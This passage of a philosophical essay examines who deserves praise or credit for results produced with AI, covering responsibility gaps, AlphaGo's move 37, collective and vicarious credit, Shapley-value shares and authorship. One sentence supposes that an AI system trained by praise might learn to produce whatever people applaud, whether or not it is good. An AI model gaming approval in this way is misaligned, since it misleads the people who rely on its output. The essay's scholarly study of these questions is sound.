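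The Centre for AI in Education's *Who Gets Credit for the Idea in the Age of Generative AI?* (2026) calls framing a problem and deciding what to ask "conceptual labour". It argues that this work becomes more important as AI makes it easier to turn an idea into a polished document, but that it remains hard to prove who did it. The article's examples come from universities, where a doctoral student may supply the central idea for a grant application but be ineligible to lead it. If a nurse had first told Ruth how many appointments ended with no change, Ruth could have put the remark into a prompt and had a finished plan by the evening, with nothing in it to show where the idea came from. The nurse would then deserve much of the credit for framing the problem. The article suggests keeping brief notes of who contributed which ideas, but warns that powerful people may control the notes.

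Ruth's checking is also easy to overlook, because nothing bad happened to the eleven patients. An article on AIhub describes this as a general problem for people who correct AI systems. It starts from the idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The article adds that such people also prevent most failures, and that the AI then gets credit for being reliable.

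Checking the plan would not by itself make it Ruth's, just as a referee who finds a mistake in a scientific paper does not become the discoverer of what the paper reports. But a plan for treating patients is of little use until someone has good reason to trust it, and Ruth supplied that reason by testing this one. If she were unlucky and flu kept her technicians at home for months, the plan would fail and she would have no achievement to claim, but her work on it would deserve just as much respect.

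A gap in praise seems most likely at Colin's clinic. The developers deserve praise for building a system that can draft plans like Colin's, but they knew nothing about his waiting list, and he knew very little about the plan.

### Taking the blame and claiming the praise

Suppose that, after long and careful tests, Ruth later lets an AI system sort the scans. It marks one patient's scan as unchanged, for reasons that nobody can reconstruct, and he loses the sight in one eye. Ruth was not at fault, but most people would think well of her if she visited him and said that she took responsibility. Colin's staff, by contrast, would probably scoff if he announced that he took the credit for his successful plan.

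Kiener (2025) argues that people can take responsibility in the way Ruth does. He treats taking responsibility as a "normative power", a power to change what people owe each other simply by communicating that one is doing so. Promising is the most familiar example. Someone who promises to help a friend move house acquires a duty to help that she may not have had before.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had earlier made a stronger proposal, that military commanders should accept "blame (or praise)" in advance for whatever autonomous weapons did, as a condition of holding the post. Kiener objects that blame requires fault. People can blame a commander who is at fault whether or not she has agreed to it, but her agreement cannot make blame fitting if she is not at fault, just as people cannot make themselves worthy of hatred by declaring that they are. He also rejects punishing her without fault.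 The law allows this for some offenses, but mostly for less serious ones that carry little stigma, unlike killing civilians.

In his view, Ruth can take on answerability, either in advance or after the harm has happened. She may then owe the patient an explanation, an apology, continued attention to how he is doing, and steps to prevent another such error.

Kiener's main argument extends David Owens's account of promises. A person who receives a promise gains some control over what the promisor is obliged to do, since she can release him or hold him to it. Owens thinks promising exists because people have an interest in this kind of control. Kiener argues that people harmed by AI have a similar interest. It matters to Ruth's patient that somebody owes him an explanation and that he can decide whether to insist on it, because this gives him an active part in what happens next.

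Kiener thinks only people who took part in developing or using the system have the power to take responsibility for the man's injury, because a stranger who tried might insult him. Kiener considers the gesture more valuable when it comes from someone close to the outcome, as users usually are, or from someone who made an important contribution, as a developer may have. Taking responsibility may even be a duty if the harm is severe and nobody else can do so meaningfully. Employers could also make answerability a condition of some jobs. Where it remains voluntary, people may decline, and the gap will then stay open.

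One could object that Ruth already owes a badly injured patient an explanation, so her declaration adds nothing. Kiener replies that wanting somebody to have an obligation does not create one. A neighbor isn't obliged to paint a man's house just because the man wants him to be. Kiener grants that a victim's needs might sometimes create duties by themselves, but even then a declaration can make a vague duty more definite and show the victim whom to ask.

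Kiener doubts that people could take responsibility for good outcomes in the way they can for harm, though he leaves the question open.

His objection to Champagne and Tonkens also applies to praise. Whether Colin deserves praise depends on what he has done, not on whether he claims it. Strictly speaking, then, nobody can take on blame or praise at will. The two seem different because people who say "I take the blame" usually mean they will deal with the consequences, while people who say "I take the credit" want others to think well of them.

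Ruth's declaration imposes a burden on Ruth herself, whereas Colin's would impose one on other people, who would have to admire him or perhaps promote him ahead of a colleague. People can bind only themselves in this way. A woman can't put her friend in debt by promising that the friend will pay her $50.

A volunteer is also more useful to someone who has been harmed than to someone who has benefited. Ruth can give the injured patient an explanation and look after him even though she was not at fault. A patient whose sight the new plan saved may want somebody to thank, but a volunteer would not satisfy her, because she wants to thank the person who saved it.

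Colin could make himself answerable for the plan now that it has succeeded. He could offer to explain it to other clinics and deal with any problems they find. To do this well he would have to learn how the plan works, and he might deserve praise for that effort, but he still would not deserve praise for devising the plan.

Taking responsibility in advance is different, because it can require a real sacrifice. If Ruth stakes her job on a plan before anyone knows whether it will work, she shows how committed she is to her patients, and Maslen and colleagues think praise responds to exactly this kind of commitment, which involves personal sacrifice. Colin could have staked his job too, but he had checked nothing, so he would mainly have been gambling with his patients' sight.

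## Praising the AI system itself

Neither Colin nor the developers have much claim to the plan for his clinic, but the AI system that drafted it might. Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* that AI systems can have achievements of their own. His example is AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, which he thinks has the essential features of an achievement as Bradford describes them and belongs directly to AlphaGo.

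Even if AlphaGo achieved something, it may not deserve praise. Bradford accepts that an art heist can be an achievement, but few people would praise the thieves. Whether AlphaGo deserves praise is also a separate question from whether praising it would do any good. Parents praise a toddler for putting her shoes on the right feet because praise encourages her, without first deciding whether she deserves it.

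### AlphaGo and Bradford's conditions

Competence is the easiest of Bradford's conditions for AlphaGo to meet. She requires enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions bring about the result, and AlphaGo's calculations contain something similar. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains that a policy network picks out a small range of good moves and a value network estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. A search procedure combines the two, so AlphaGo explores only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Its estimates were about the right subject, drew on many earlier games, and were accurate enough to beat Lee four times. If they count as beliefs, AlphaGo knew far more about winning at Go than Colin knew about running a clinic. Even if they don't, perhaps because beliefs require a conscious mind, AlphaGo could still be competent on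 Karlan's account, which requires only the right capacities and dispositions.

Luck isn't a serious objection to praising AlphaGo either. Move 37 might have been a fluke if taken alone, but AlphaGo selected it in the same way as its other moves and won the match. AlphaGo was arguably lucky to have such good engineers, but Lee was also lucky in his talent and his teachers, and people still credit him with his achievements.

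Difficulty is much harder to establish, because Bradford measures it by effort and it is unclear what would count as effort in a computer. If we count calculations, a badly written program that needed ten times as many to find the same moves would have achieved more. The definition of effort that Danaher and Nyholm borrow, a capacity to overcome aversive experiences, excludes AlphaGo unless it had such experiences. The difficulty of Go for people doesn't make AlphaGo's play an achievement, just as the difficulty of climbing Everest doesn't make a helicopter flight to the summit an achievement.

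A defender of AlphaGo could reasonably call beating Lee difficult, in the everyday sense that hardly anyone, and no earlier machine, could have done it, but difficulty in this sense isn't the same as effort.

### An achievement without value?

If this looser kind of difficulty is enough, Kieval's argument raises a problem for Bradford's view that difficult activity is valuable because it exercises the human will. AlphaGo has no human capacities to exercise, so its win might be an achievement that lacks the value Bradford thinks achievements have.

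Bradford could reply that effort is an exercise of the will, so AlphaGo made no effort and achieved nothing. This reply keeps her theory consistent, and I suspect many readers would accept it. But if she instead broadens her idea of difficulty to include what AlphaGo does, difficulty no longer guarantees that anyone has exercised a will, and she needs another reason to think difficulty is valuable.

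In Hirji's broader theory, set out in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, an achievement can express any of a range of valuable capacities. This gives some support to praising AlphaGo, which arguably has something like a capacity for strategy, but a defender would still have to explain why exercising that capacity is good for AlphaGo. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) treats an achievement as contributing to the achiever's welfare, apart from any value in the product. If nothing can go well or badly for AlphaGo, winning cannot contribute to its welfare.

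"Valueless" has a narrow meaning here, since the product may still be worth a great deal. In *Coopting Artificial Achievement*, Sharadin (2023) argues that people should celebrate a boom in artificial achievements because it will produce public value, meaning benefits that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that aren't used up when someone enjoys them. A new Go opening is an example, because anyone can play it once it is known. Such benefits are a reason to be glad that AlphaGo exists, but they don't alone justify praising it.

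### Approving of an ability

*Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) argues that AI can be creative, and in doing so describes something between admiring a move and praising the player. Many philosophers think creativity requires intentional agency, or acting on goals that one consciously represents and desires. Berys Gaut imagines someone who knocks over some paints in a studio and happens to make a beautiful, original picture on a canvas. That person has not been creative. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes add that to call someone creative is to praise them, and that praise is inappropriate for those who are not responsible for what they do.

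Pearson and colleagues instead argue that spilling the paint was not creative because the person could not do it again. They define creativity as an ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things repeatedly and not at random. Intention is good evidence of this ability, but so is a long run of successes or a habit of adjusting when something goes wrong. If a black box kept producing masterpieces, people would call it creative even if it could not explain any of them. A machine that made one painting and then broke down would not count as creative, but Emily Brontë does, although she is known for a single novel, because she planned *Wuthering Heights* carefully and writing it took innumerable smaller creative feats.

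People usually mean it as praise when they call another person creative, but Pearson and colleagues think that people who call an AI system creative are approving of its ability "without any attribution of desert". This fits the commentators in Seoul rather well, since they could admire AlphaGo's ability to find moves like move 37, and look forward to more of them, without supposing that it deserved anything.

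In games, however, approval of an ability is close to praise, because praise for a player depends so much on skill. If praising Lee for move 78 only meant recognizing his skill at Go, AlphaGo would deserve the same praise for move 37. But people were probably also praising Lee for the years he had spent developing that skill, and for finding the move after he had lost three games in a row and could no longer win the match.

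Pearson and colleagues also try to show that ordinary usage is changing. They found that the phrase "creative AI" became much more common in English-language books from about 2017, and that its use in news articles has risen recently too. They acknowledge that some writers who use the phrase may be denying that AI is creative. It can also mean AI for creative work, as "creative software" does, so the counts are weak evidence of what people believe.

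### The comparison with companies

The philosopher Christian List defends a bolder view, that some AI systems could be responsible for what they do. He starts from organized groups such as companies. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he argues that a group can be responsible in a way that is not reducible to its members' responsibility.

A three-member committee shows how this might happen. Amir, Beth and Chen will fund a medical project only if it is both important and feasible. Amir thinks it is both, Beth thinks it is important but not feasible, and Chen thinks it is feasible but not important. They vote on the two questions separately, and the project passes each vote two to one. It gets the money, although two of the three would have turned it down. If the project leads to a cure, credit for choosing it seems to belong to the committee more than to Beth or Chen.

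List (2021) extends the comparison to AI, since companies and AI systems are both agents that pursue goals without being human. He defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent its goals, and a capacity to act on both. AlphaGo arguably meets this definition. But Altehenger and Menges (2024) point out in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that toddlers and many animals do too, so responsibility must require more. List also requires moral agency, knowledge and control, and he sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not have all three, even if existing systems do not.

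List is mainly concerned with harm. He suggests backing an AI system's responsibility with assets or insurance, so that the system or its legal representatives could pay fines and compensation. He also thinks regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers designed it to be moral or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022) disputes this condition in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*. A victim can spend compensation even if the system that pays it feels no remorse, but a reward is less useful to a system with nothing to spend it on. DeepMind, for example, pledged AlphaGo's winnings to organizations that could use the money.

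The comparison with companies is also weaker for praise than for liability. When people praise a company, its staff can feel proud, and some of them probably did something to deserve the praise. Even on the funding committee, three people thought about the project. AlphaGo has no members whose actions or feelings could give praise for it a similar basis.

### Consciousness, motive and the reply to a compliment

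*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) argues that robots cannot be morally responsible because, as products of engineering, they lack the necessary kind of autonomy. This seems too strong as an objection to praising skill, because a girl whose parents decided before her birth that she would be a chess champion, and trained her from the age of four, would still get the credit for her games. However, she could at some point have given up chess, an option AlphaGo did not have with Go.

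AlphaGo presumably felt nothing when it won, but that alone does not make praise inappropriate, since people still praise Mozart, who can no longer enjoy it. Consciousness matters more to earning praise than to receiving it. If praise responds to commitment that involves sacrifice, as Maslen and colleagues think, it is hard to see what AlphaGo sacrificed to win at Go, since there was nothing else it wanted to do. List thinks there might be a case for giving AI systems a stronger moral status if they became conscious, but in 2021 he considered this very hypothetical.

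The lack of a suitable motive is a problem mainly for moral praise. AlphaGo had a goal only in the thin sense that its calculations favored moves likely to win, but that may be all the motive a player needs in a game. A program trained only to sort images accurately, however, does not find a tumor for the patient's sake, so it fails the common requirement that a praiseworthy agent do the right thing for the right reasons.

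Some philosophers also think that praise addresses its target and makes sense only if the target can respond. On one account that Telech discusses, praise invites a person to join in valuing what they did. AlphaGo could not have accepted such an invitation. Mozart is dead and cannot accept one now, but he could have when he wrote his operas.

Language models complicate this test because they can generate a gracious reply to a compliment. Altehenger and Menges doubted in 2024 that such models could explain or justify their decisions and thought it unclear whether they could ask for forgiveness. A gracious reply is weak evidence, since developers train these models on a great deal of human conversation.

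### Praising a system because it helps

It might still be worth praising a system that has done nothing to deserve it. Altehenger and Menges make a similar argument about blame, asking whether it can still do what it normally does for people when its target is an AI system. If a self-driving car puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety, people who blame the car can show each other that they care about pedestrians and can discuss how cars ought to behave, even if the car understands none of this. Similarly, people condemn slaveholders who died long ago, and the living learn from those conversations. Altehenger and Menges conclude that there is some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it.

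Much of this also applies to praise. Doctors who praise a program for catching a small tumor may remind each other to look for small tumors, and a clinic can reasonably rely more on a system that has performed well.

But one of their arguments does not apply to praise. Blaming someone who isn't blameworthy usually harms them unfairly, but Altehenger and Menges doubt that blame can harm an AI system, so they don't see this as an objection to blaming one. Undeserved praise is unfair to other people who deserved more, and they can lose out just as easily when the praise goes to a machine. In the experiments by Epstein and colleagues, describing an AI system as an artist reduced the human artist's share of the money. If Ruth's hospital congratulated its AI system on the new clinic, the hospital might forget that she had tested the plan and found the eleven patients.

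Praise could also improve the system. Altehenger and Menges imagine AI systems that learn from blame, either because a supervisor reprograms them or because they update themselves. Developers could use praise in the same way, but the system might learn to produce whatever people applaud, whether or not it is good.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, has a similar worry about people. Gogoshin takes the main purposes of praise and blame to be encouraging responsible behavior and getting people to repair the harm they have done, but doubts that praise and blame reliably achieve either. Someone might keep a promise only to avoid blame, or come to care more about winning praise than about the reasons that justify it. Gogoshin also cites psychological research in which praise and blame undermined moral motivation.

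Gogoshin takes one example from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota used to fire assembly-line workers for mistakes, so workers hid small problems until they grew large, and the cars had many defects. Toyota later began to treat each reported problem as useful information about the whole process, and it became known for high quality. Gogoshin accepts that responsibility gaps arise where people use AI, but denies that they are unique to AI or that AI itself causes them. Gogoshin also doesn't think the gaps threaten what matters, because people can cooperate, trust each other and prevent harm without deciding who ultimately deserves what.

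The Toyota story is better evidence against blame than against praise. According to Waller, the company also started treating workers who reported problems as valuable contributors, which sounds much like giving them credit. Gogoshin is also writing about moral responsibility, whereas credit for a discovery or a translation often affects who gets the next job. Still, if Gogoshin is right about the purposes of praise, there is little reason to praise AI systems, because developers can adjust them directly and people are the ones who need encouragement.

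### Closing the gap or naming the cause

Saying that AlphaGo found move 37 does more than name a cause. Aja Huang's hand also caused the move, but AlphaGo's ability explains why the move was so good and why more good moves were likely to follow. However, this explanation doesn't identify anyone who deserves praise. If AlphaGo achieved its win without being praiseworthy, people who thought praise was missing have no reason to change their minds.

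They might also change their minds because they find, on reflection, that they only ever wanted to express the kind of approval that Pearson and colleagues describe. AlphaGo is a suitable object of that approval, so there would never have been a gap. This seems plausible for a board game, but less so for a patient whose tumor a program has caught. She wants to thank somebody, which is different from approving of the program's accuracy.

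A future system that deserved praise would close the gap for its own results, because the praise would have a fitting recipient. But it would not restore the opportunities that Danaher and Nyholm worry about. Ewa would still have lost the pun in chapter nine, though to a praiseworthy colleague instead of a tool, much as Lee could have lost his place at the top to a stronger human player.

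## Shared and vicarious credit

AlphaGo's engineers, Colin and AlphaGo itself each have a weak claim to praise for the particular results discussed so far. In 2025 the philosopher Daniela Vacek proposed two other ways to assign credit. A result that AI produces can be a collective achievement, which belongs to a group and not to any one member alone, or a vicarious achievement, which one party gets credit for because of what another did on its behalf. It can also be both. If a hospital got credit for what its software did, the credit would be vicarious and also go to a group.

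Neither answer requires any single person to have done enough to deserve the praise alone. But a collective achievement seems to require an actual group, not just people who happened to contribute. A vicarious achievement seems to require a relation between two parties that makes it right to credit one with the other's work. Paying for the work can't be enough, since someone who commissions a portrait doesn't get credit for painting it.

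### Teams that include a machine

If an avalanche dog smelled a buried skier and three rescuers dug him out, people would say the team found him. None of the rescuers could have smelled him, and few people think a dog can deserve praise the way a person can, but nobody would feel that any praise was missing. If AlphaGo and its engineers were a team like this, one could say the team found move 37.

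Danaher's co-author Sven Nyholm had earlier given a reason to think of people and machines in this way. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), a paper about harm done by self-driving cars and military robots, Nyholm sorts agents by what they can do. His example of a very simple agent, borrowed from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. More advanced agents follow rules while pursuing their goals, and some do so under an authority who can stop them. Responsible agents can also understand criticism of their actions and reply with reasons. Nyholm thinks a self-driving car pursues goals, follows rules and acts under supervision, but cannot discuss its reasons.

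Nyholm argues that whether a supervised agent acts alone depends on who started the activity and whose goal it serves. A child who plays with its toys while its parents watch acts alone. If a parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks that it does it properly, they are acting together, even though the child does most of the work. Self-driving cars and military robots pursue goals that people have set, so Nyholm counts them as collaborators too.

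Nyholm then imagines an adult who gets a child to do most of the work of robbing a bank. The adult is responsible because he started and supervised the robbery and is the only full moral agent of the two. In the same way, the people who start and supervise a machine's work are responsible for what it does. Unpredictability alone does not excuse them, since someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomizing algorithm is responsible for the harm it causes. Nyholm accepts that there could be a genuine gap if people lost control of an advanced robot, or if a military robot appeared on the battlefield out of nowhere.

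Praise doesn't follow the same pattern as blame in his two examples with children. The adult gets the blame for the robbery, but a neighbor who admires the tidy lawn would probably congratulate the child, even though raking it was the parent's idea. The parent might deserve some praise for teaching the child to help. A supervisor can be responsible for the harm another person does without deserving much praise for the good that person does. So even if AlphaGo and its engineers were collaborating, the engineers don't necessarily deserve praise for move 37. Nyholm himself later denied, with Danaher, that they were responsible for AlphaGo's particular moves.

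When several people are involved with a machine, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises it, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands at least roughly how it works. He adds that owning the machine or holding a certain job can also make someone responsible. Colin does fairly well on these questions, because the system followed his wishes and he could have rejected its plan. But he did not understand the plan. That matters more for praise than for blame, since being able to stop a bad plan would be enough to make him blameworthy for letting it through.

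Nyholm's account also assumes that people set the goals, which is less clear with language models. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) presents COTRACE, a method for tracing how a person and an AI system shape the goals and requirements of their joint work. Prompting and interaction design could increase or reduce the model's role in shaping goals, and a larger role did not necessarily improve the results. The paper suggests that such records could help people judge others' work, for example in education. If Colin had asked only for "ideas for the clinic" and the system had chosen to work on the waiting list, he could not have claimed even the goal as his own.

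### Who belongs to the group

AlphaGo's engineers worked for the same company towards the same goal, so it is easy to see building AlphaGo as their collective achievement. The people who contributed to Colin's plan have much less in common. Colin has never met the developers, and neither he nor they know most of the people whose writing trained the system.

Nyholm noticed a similar problem with self-driving cars. A car that takes its owner to the grocery store also helps its manufacturer serve a customer, but the owner and the manufacturer may not be working together in any obvious sense. De Jong (2019) replies to Nyholm in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, arguing that worries about responsibility gaps are still justified in such cases.

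Philosophers usually use "collective responsibility" to mean causing harm and being blameworthy for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005). *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* points out that the term can mean either that each of several individuals is responsible or that a collective agent, such as an organization, is. If we apply the first meaning to praise, we still have to find individuals who deserve it. The second fits DeepMind, which can decide what to do with prize money, but not Colin, the developers and several million writers, who cannot decide anything together.

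People can also share responsibility through solidarity. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* describes groups whose members answer for what only some of them did, because they identify with those who did it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought such solidarity involved shared interests, affection and a common fate. Something similar happens with success. A receptionist at DeepMind could reasonably have said "we won" after AlphaGo's match in Seoul. But she would not deserve more praise for its play than a receptionist at the company next door, so solidarity seems to let people share in celebrating a success more than in the merit for it.

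In 2024, the philosopher Isaac Taylor concluded that collective responsibility would be of limited use in filling the gaps that arise when AI makes high-stakes decisions and no individual is responsible. He argued that some models of collective responsibility do not fit these cases and that, even where a group is responsible, the problems of having no responsible individual may remain. Wood (2024) replied that, in the military at least, someone is almost always plainly responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it.

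Wood's reply does not help much with praise. Colin decided to use the plan. If it had been a bad one, he could be to blame for everything that followed, but deciding to use a good plan does not make him praiseworthy for its contents. Taylor's point about drawbacks applies to praise more easily. If we decide that Ewa, her publisher and the translation software collectively achieved the pun in chapter nine, there is now someone to credit for it, but Ewa has had no more chance to use her talent than before.

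The group answer is most convincing when the people understand much of what the machine is doing and their work depends closely on its work. The avalanche team is like this, because the handler trained the dog, chose where to search and knew what its barking meant. Ruth's work with the AI system on her clinic is similar. Move 37 is a harder case. If the group includes only the engineers, nobody in it understood the move. If it also includes AlphaGo, the group did find the move, but one can still ask why the engineers should get praise for AlphaGo's part.

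### From liability to praise

Vicarious achievement has a legal counterpart in vicarious liability, under which an employer has to pay for certain harms that an employee causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. For example, if a bakery's driver carelessly backs into a customer's fence while delivering bread, the bakery may have to pay for the repair.

*Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), an essay in the *Indiana Law Journal*, explains why vicarious liability might also suit algorithms. When a typhoon harms someone, the victim bears the loss, but when a person does, that person may have to pay. An algorithm is an artifact rather than a natural phenomenon or a person. People can train it and switch it off, and a person or company is usually behind it. Making that party pay could compensate victims and encourage companies to be careful, though according to the essay, the law still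 needs a suitable model. *Employer's Vicarious Liability for Damage Caused by an AI Worker* (2025) considers whether vicarious liability is the best rule for employers who use autonomous AI in place of human workers.

Suppose one of the bakery's employees invents a wonderful rye loaf. The owner, who takes no interest in bread, has never tasted it. The bakery gets more customers and the owner gets richer, but the praise for the recipe belongs to the baker, not to him, even though she invented the loaf during working hours with his flour.

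If a bakery's driver damages a fence, liability can transfer to the bakery because liability is largely about who should bear the cost, and the bakery's money repairs the fence as well as the driver's would. Praise cannot transfer this way, because praise for a recipe is accurate only if it goes to someone who helped create it. The reasons for making employers pay also have little to do with merit. Employers profit from the work, can reduce its risks, and usually have more money than their employees, all of which can be true of a bakery owner with no skill at baking.

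Reward does transfer easily. The owner gets the profits from the rye loaf, just as he pays for the fence, and few people would call this a philosophical problem. A company that owns an AI system can likewise sell what the system produces. But we can't infer who deserves praise for a result from who gets the money for it.

In horse racing, the owner of the winning horse receives the trophy although the horse ran the race, which someone who believes in vicarious achievements could cite as an example. An owner who chose the foal, found the right trainer and kept the horse through two bad seasons seems to deserve some credit, while one who inherited the horse a week before the race doesn't seem to. This difference suggests that the first owner deserves credit because of what she did herself, in which case her credit isn't wholly vicarious.

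A better reply is that the first owner's efforts may earn her credit for winning the race, and not merely for choosing a foal and a trainer well. Winning was her goal, and she arranged for the horse to achieve it. Similarly, it is natural to say that DeepMind beat Lee, even though no one there could have beaten him at Go. If this is right, vicarious credit works best for a broad result that someone set out to achieve, and less well for a particular step that nobody had in mind, such as move 37 or the pun in chapter nine.

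People feel proud of things that others have done. *I Feel Different, but in Every Case I Feel Proud* reports an experiment that compared pride in one's own achievement, a group's and another person's. On a three-item measure, pride averaged 6.39, 6.27 and 6.16 respectively, with no significant differences between them, compared with 5.22 in a control condition. Participants felt most responsible for their own achievements, less responsible for a group's, and least responsible for another person's, even less than participants in the control condition felt. So people can feel very proud of an achievement while recognizing that they weren't responsible for it. Colin might be proud of what his AI system did in the same way, and he would be mistaken only if he also thought that the plan showed his own ability.

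### Teams and their marginal members

Danaher and Nyholm suggest emphasizing teams as one remedy for achievement gaps in the workplace, though they present this more as a way of making the problem look smaller than as a solution. Their argument had assumed that work is meaningful only if a person plays a significant part in producing something valuable. But many of the greatest human achievements were collective, and a product suffers if anyone in the chain fails. Perhaps they had been too dismissive of the touring musician's road crew, whose work they had compared to that of maintenance workers. If so, people who work alongside machines might still feel like valuable members of a team, even if their tasks have changed.

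However, Danaher and Nyholm worry that this might "ring hollow" to workers whose new roles are marginal. They say these workers would have to feel that their tasks were essential to the collective effort, as "a necessary part of a sufficient set of causes".

Suppose Ewa now has the maintenance job. The publisher could not print the book if nobody repaired the garbled files, so her work is a necessary part of what was sufficient to produce it. The same is true of the work of the person who spends five minutes a year renewing the software license. Someone who passes the test made a difference to the result, but that difference may have been small and may have required no skill.

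Whether a team member can share credit also depends on what the credit is for. The road crew can be proud of the concert, since it needed lighting and sound as well as music. They have less reason to be proud of the guitar solo. Ewa can truthfully say that she helped publish a Polish novel, but she used to translate such novels herself, and her employer can't restore that achievement by inviting her to the launch party.

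Team credit is more convincing if the worker influences the result. If Ewa noticed while repairing the files that the software always translated a certain insult too politely, and the publisher let her change it, she would share credit for the translation as well as the book. But this would change her job, not just how people describe it.

### The people whose work trained the system

AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, and language models learn from huge amounts of human writing. The players and writers were not members of the teams that built these systems. Most did not know that anyone would use their work this way, and some would have objected.

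If the software's pun on the name of a Polish town came from an old guidebook, the guidebook's author would deserve the credit. The apparent gap would have been only ignorance about who thought of the pun. Often, though, an output has no single source, and removing one writer's work from the training data would barely change it, even though there would be no system if everyone's work were removed.

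One could therefore credit the writers as a group. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* considers a similar idea about harm, that if an algorithm is biased because the English language contains that bias, responsibility might extend to all English speakers, past and present. The same reasoning would give them some credit when a model writes well. This idea has some merit, since the model would have no puns without people who made them, but credit shared by everyone who has ever used English is hardly a way to distinguish one good result from another.

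The writers knew nothing about Colin's clinic and were not trying to help it. They deserve praise for the stories, recipes and medical articles they wrote, but that is separate from praise for his plan. They may still be owed money for the use of their work, because that doesn't depend on whether they deserve praise for what others do with it. Participants in the experiments by Epstein and colleagues assigned some responsibility to the crowd that made the training pictures, though less than to any of the other people involved.

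### Shares of ten

Credit would be easier to assign if we could calculate it. Economists have a method for dividing what a group produces, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Each member's share is the amount they add when the members join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Suppose a user can produce 2 good pages an hour alone, an AI system can produce 4 alone, and together they produce 10.

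| Order of joining | User adds | System adds |
|---|---|---|
| User, then system | 2 | 8 |
| System, then user | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

The user's share is 4 pages and the system's is 6. Together they produce 4 more pages than they would separately, and the method splits those extra pages equally between them.

People and AI systems can produce this kind of extra output together. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that working with AI raised performance by 16 to 24 percentage points over what people or AI achieved alone. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so the gain did not come only from adopting its answers. Users with a better sense of what the AI knew did better with its help but had no advantage working alone. The user might deserve credit for more than half of the extra 4 pages if they came from a skill like this, and less if she accepted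 every suggestion and got lucky. The Shapley value would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on the output.

The Shapley value, which averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join, can give a person far too much credit. Suppose Colin can't produce any plan alone, and the system produces nothing until someone gives it a prompt. Colin types a one-sentence prompt, and the system produces a plan worth 10. Whichever joins second adds all 10, so each averages 5, and Colin gets half the credit.

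The shares also depend on whom we count. In the pages example, suppose we replace the system with two parties, its developers and the writers whose work trained it, and assume that the system needs both. Averaging over the six possible orders now gives each of the three parties 3⅓. The user's share was 4 before, and she has done the same work. This may be a reasonable way to divide money among people who could each refuse to take part, but it would be strange if she deserved less praise because we described the system differently.

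Several parties might claim the system's 6. The developers could claim it because they built the system, the writers because their work made the system possible, and the user vicariously, because the system was working on her behalf. The company that owns the system could claim the income. These claims all have some force as grounds for payment, but as grounds for praise they face the problems already described, and perhaps nobody deserves praise for all 6.

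That would look like a quantified positive responsibility gap. But the shares add up to 10 because the method divides a fixed total, and credit may not have a fixed total. Zimmerman made this point about responsibility in 1985, when he denied that each person's responsibility shrinks simply because others are responsible too.

Suppose Ewa and a translator in Canada independently translate the same novel. Each deserves full credit for her own translation. If they instead translate half the book each, Ewa deserves less credit, but only because she has done less. She would deserve the same credit for her half if software had translated the rest. So the fact that she deserves credit for only part of a result does not by itself show that somebody is owed credit for the rest, or that praise for it is missing.

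Rewards often do have a fixed total. If the two translators win a $10,000 prize for the book, giving one of them more leaves less for the other.

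## Who counts as the author

If software had translated half of the novel, the publisher would also have to decide whose names to print on the title page. Readers can usually learn from a name there where the words came from, whom to praise for them, whom to ask about a mistake and who first owned the rights. Klenk likewise thinks the modern idea of an author links a work's origin, the praise or blame for it, and the rights over it.

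When Ewa translated novels alone, she filled all of these roles. But different people could fill them long before AI. A ghostwriter may write every word of a footballer's memoir, while the footballer puts his name on the cover and has to answer for what the book says about his old teammates.

With AI, some of the roles may be empty. Software produced the wording of Nadia's post about preserving vegetables. She has to answer for the post because she published it, but she can claim almost no credit for its botulism warning. In the United States, probably nobody owns the copyright in the text.

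### No author, one author or two

Klenk cites the philosophers Irmak and Nawar, who in 2024 described the outputs of generative AI as works without authors. This description fits Nadia's post well but Ewa's supervised novel badly, because Ewa set the tone, invented the grandmother's dialect and sent weak chapters back. Perhaps only parts of that book, such as the pun in chapter nine, lack an author.

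Van Woudenberg and colleagues, whom Klenk also discusses, argue that generative systems cannot be authors because they lack intention, understanding and other requirements of authorship. This argument rules out the software as author but leaves open whether the user is the author or the work has none.

One reason to name the user as the author is that authors have long worked with machines. A photographer is the author of her picture, even though the camera forms the image, because she chose where to stand and when to press the shutter. Colin's one-sentence request about his waiting list involved no comparable choices, so a rule that always made the user the author would give him too much credit.

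On Klenk's reading, Hurshman and colleagues propose that the user and the system share authorship, by analogy with academic practice. The title of their 2025 paper mentions the "senior author", who in many sciences directs a project and writes little of the text. That comparison seems to support the user's claim to authorship more than the system's. Klenk also finds it odd that people in this debate deny that an AI system is an author and then offer it another role that normally belongs to humans, such as co-author. Unlike a human co-author, who can refuse to let a paper go out under her name, the software that drafted Colin's plan had no standing to refuse.

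Most people may not think of authorship as all or nothing. Formosa and colleagues found in 2025 that people attributed less authorship to a writer as the amount of outside help grew, and that this did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a human or an AI, as Cao (2026) reports in *What Makes Creation Human?*

### Reasons that shape the work

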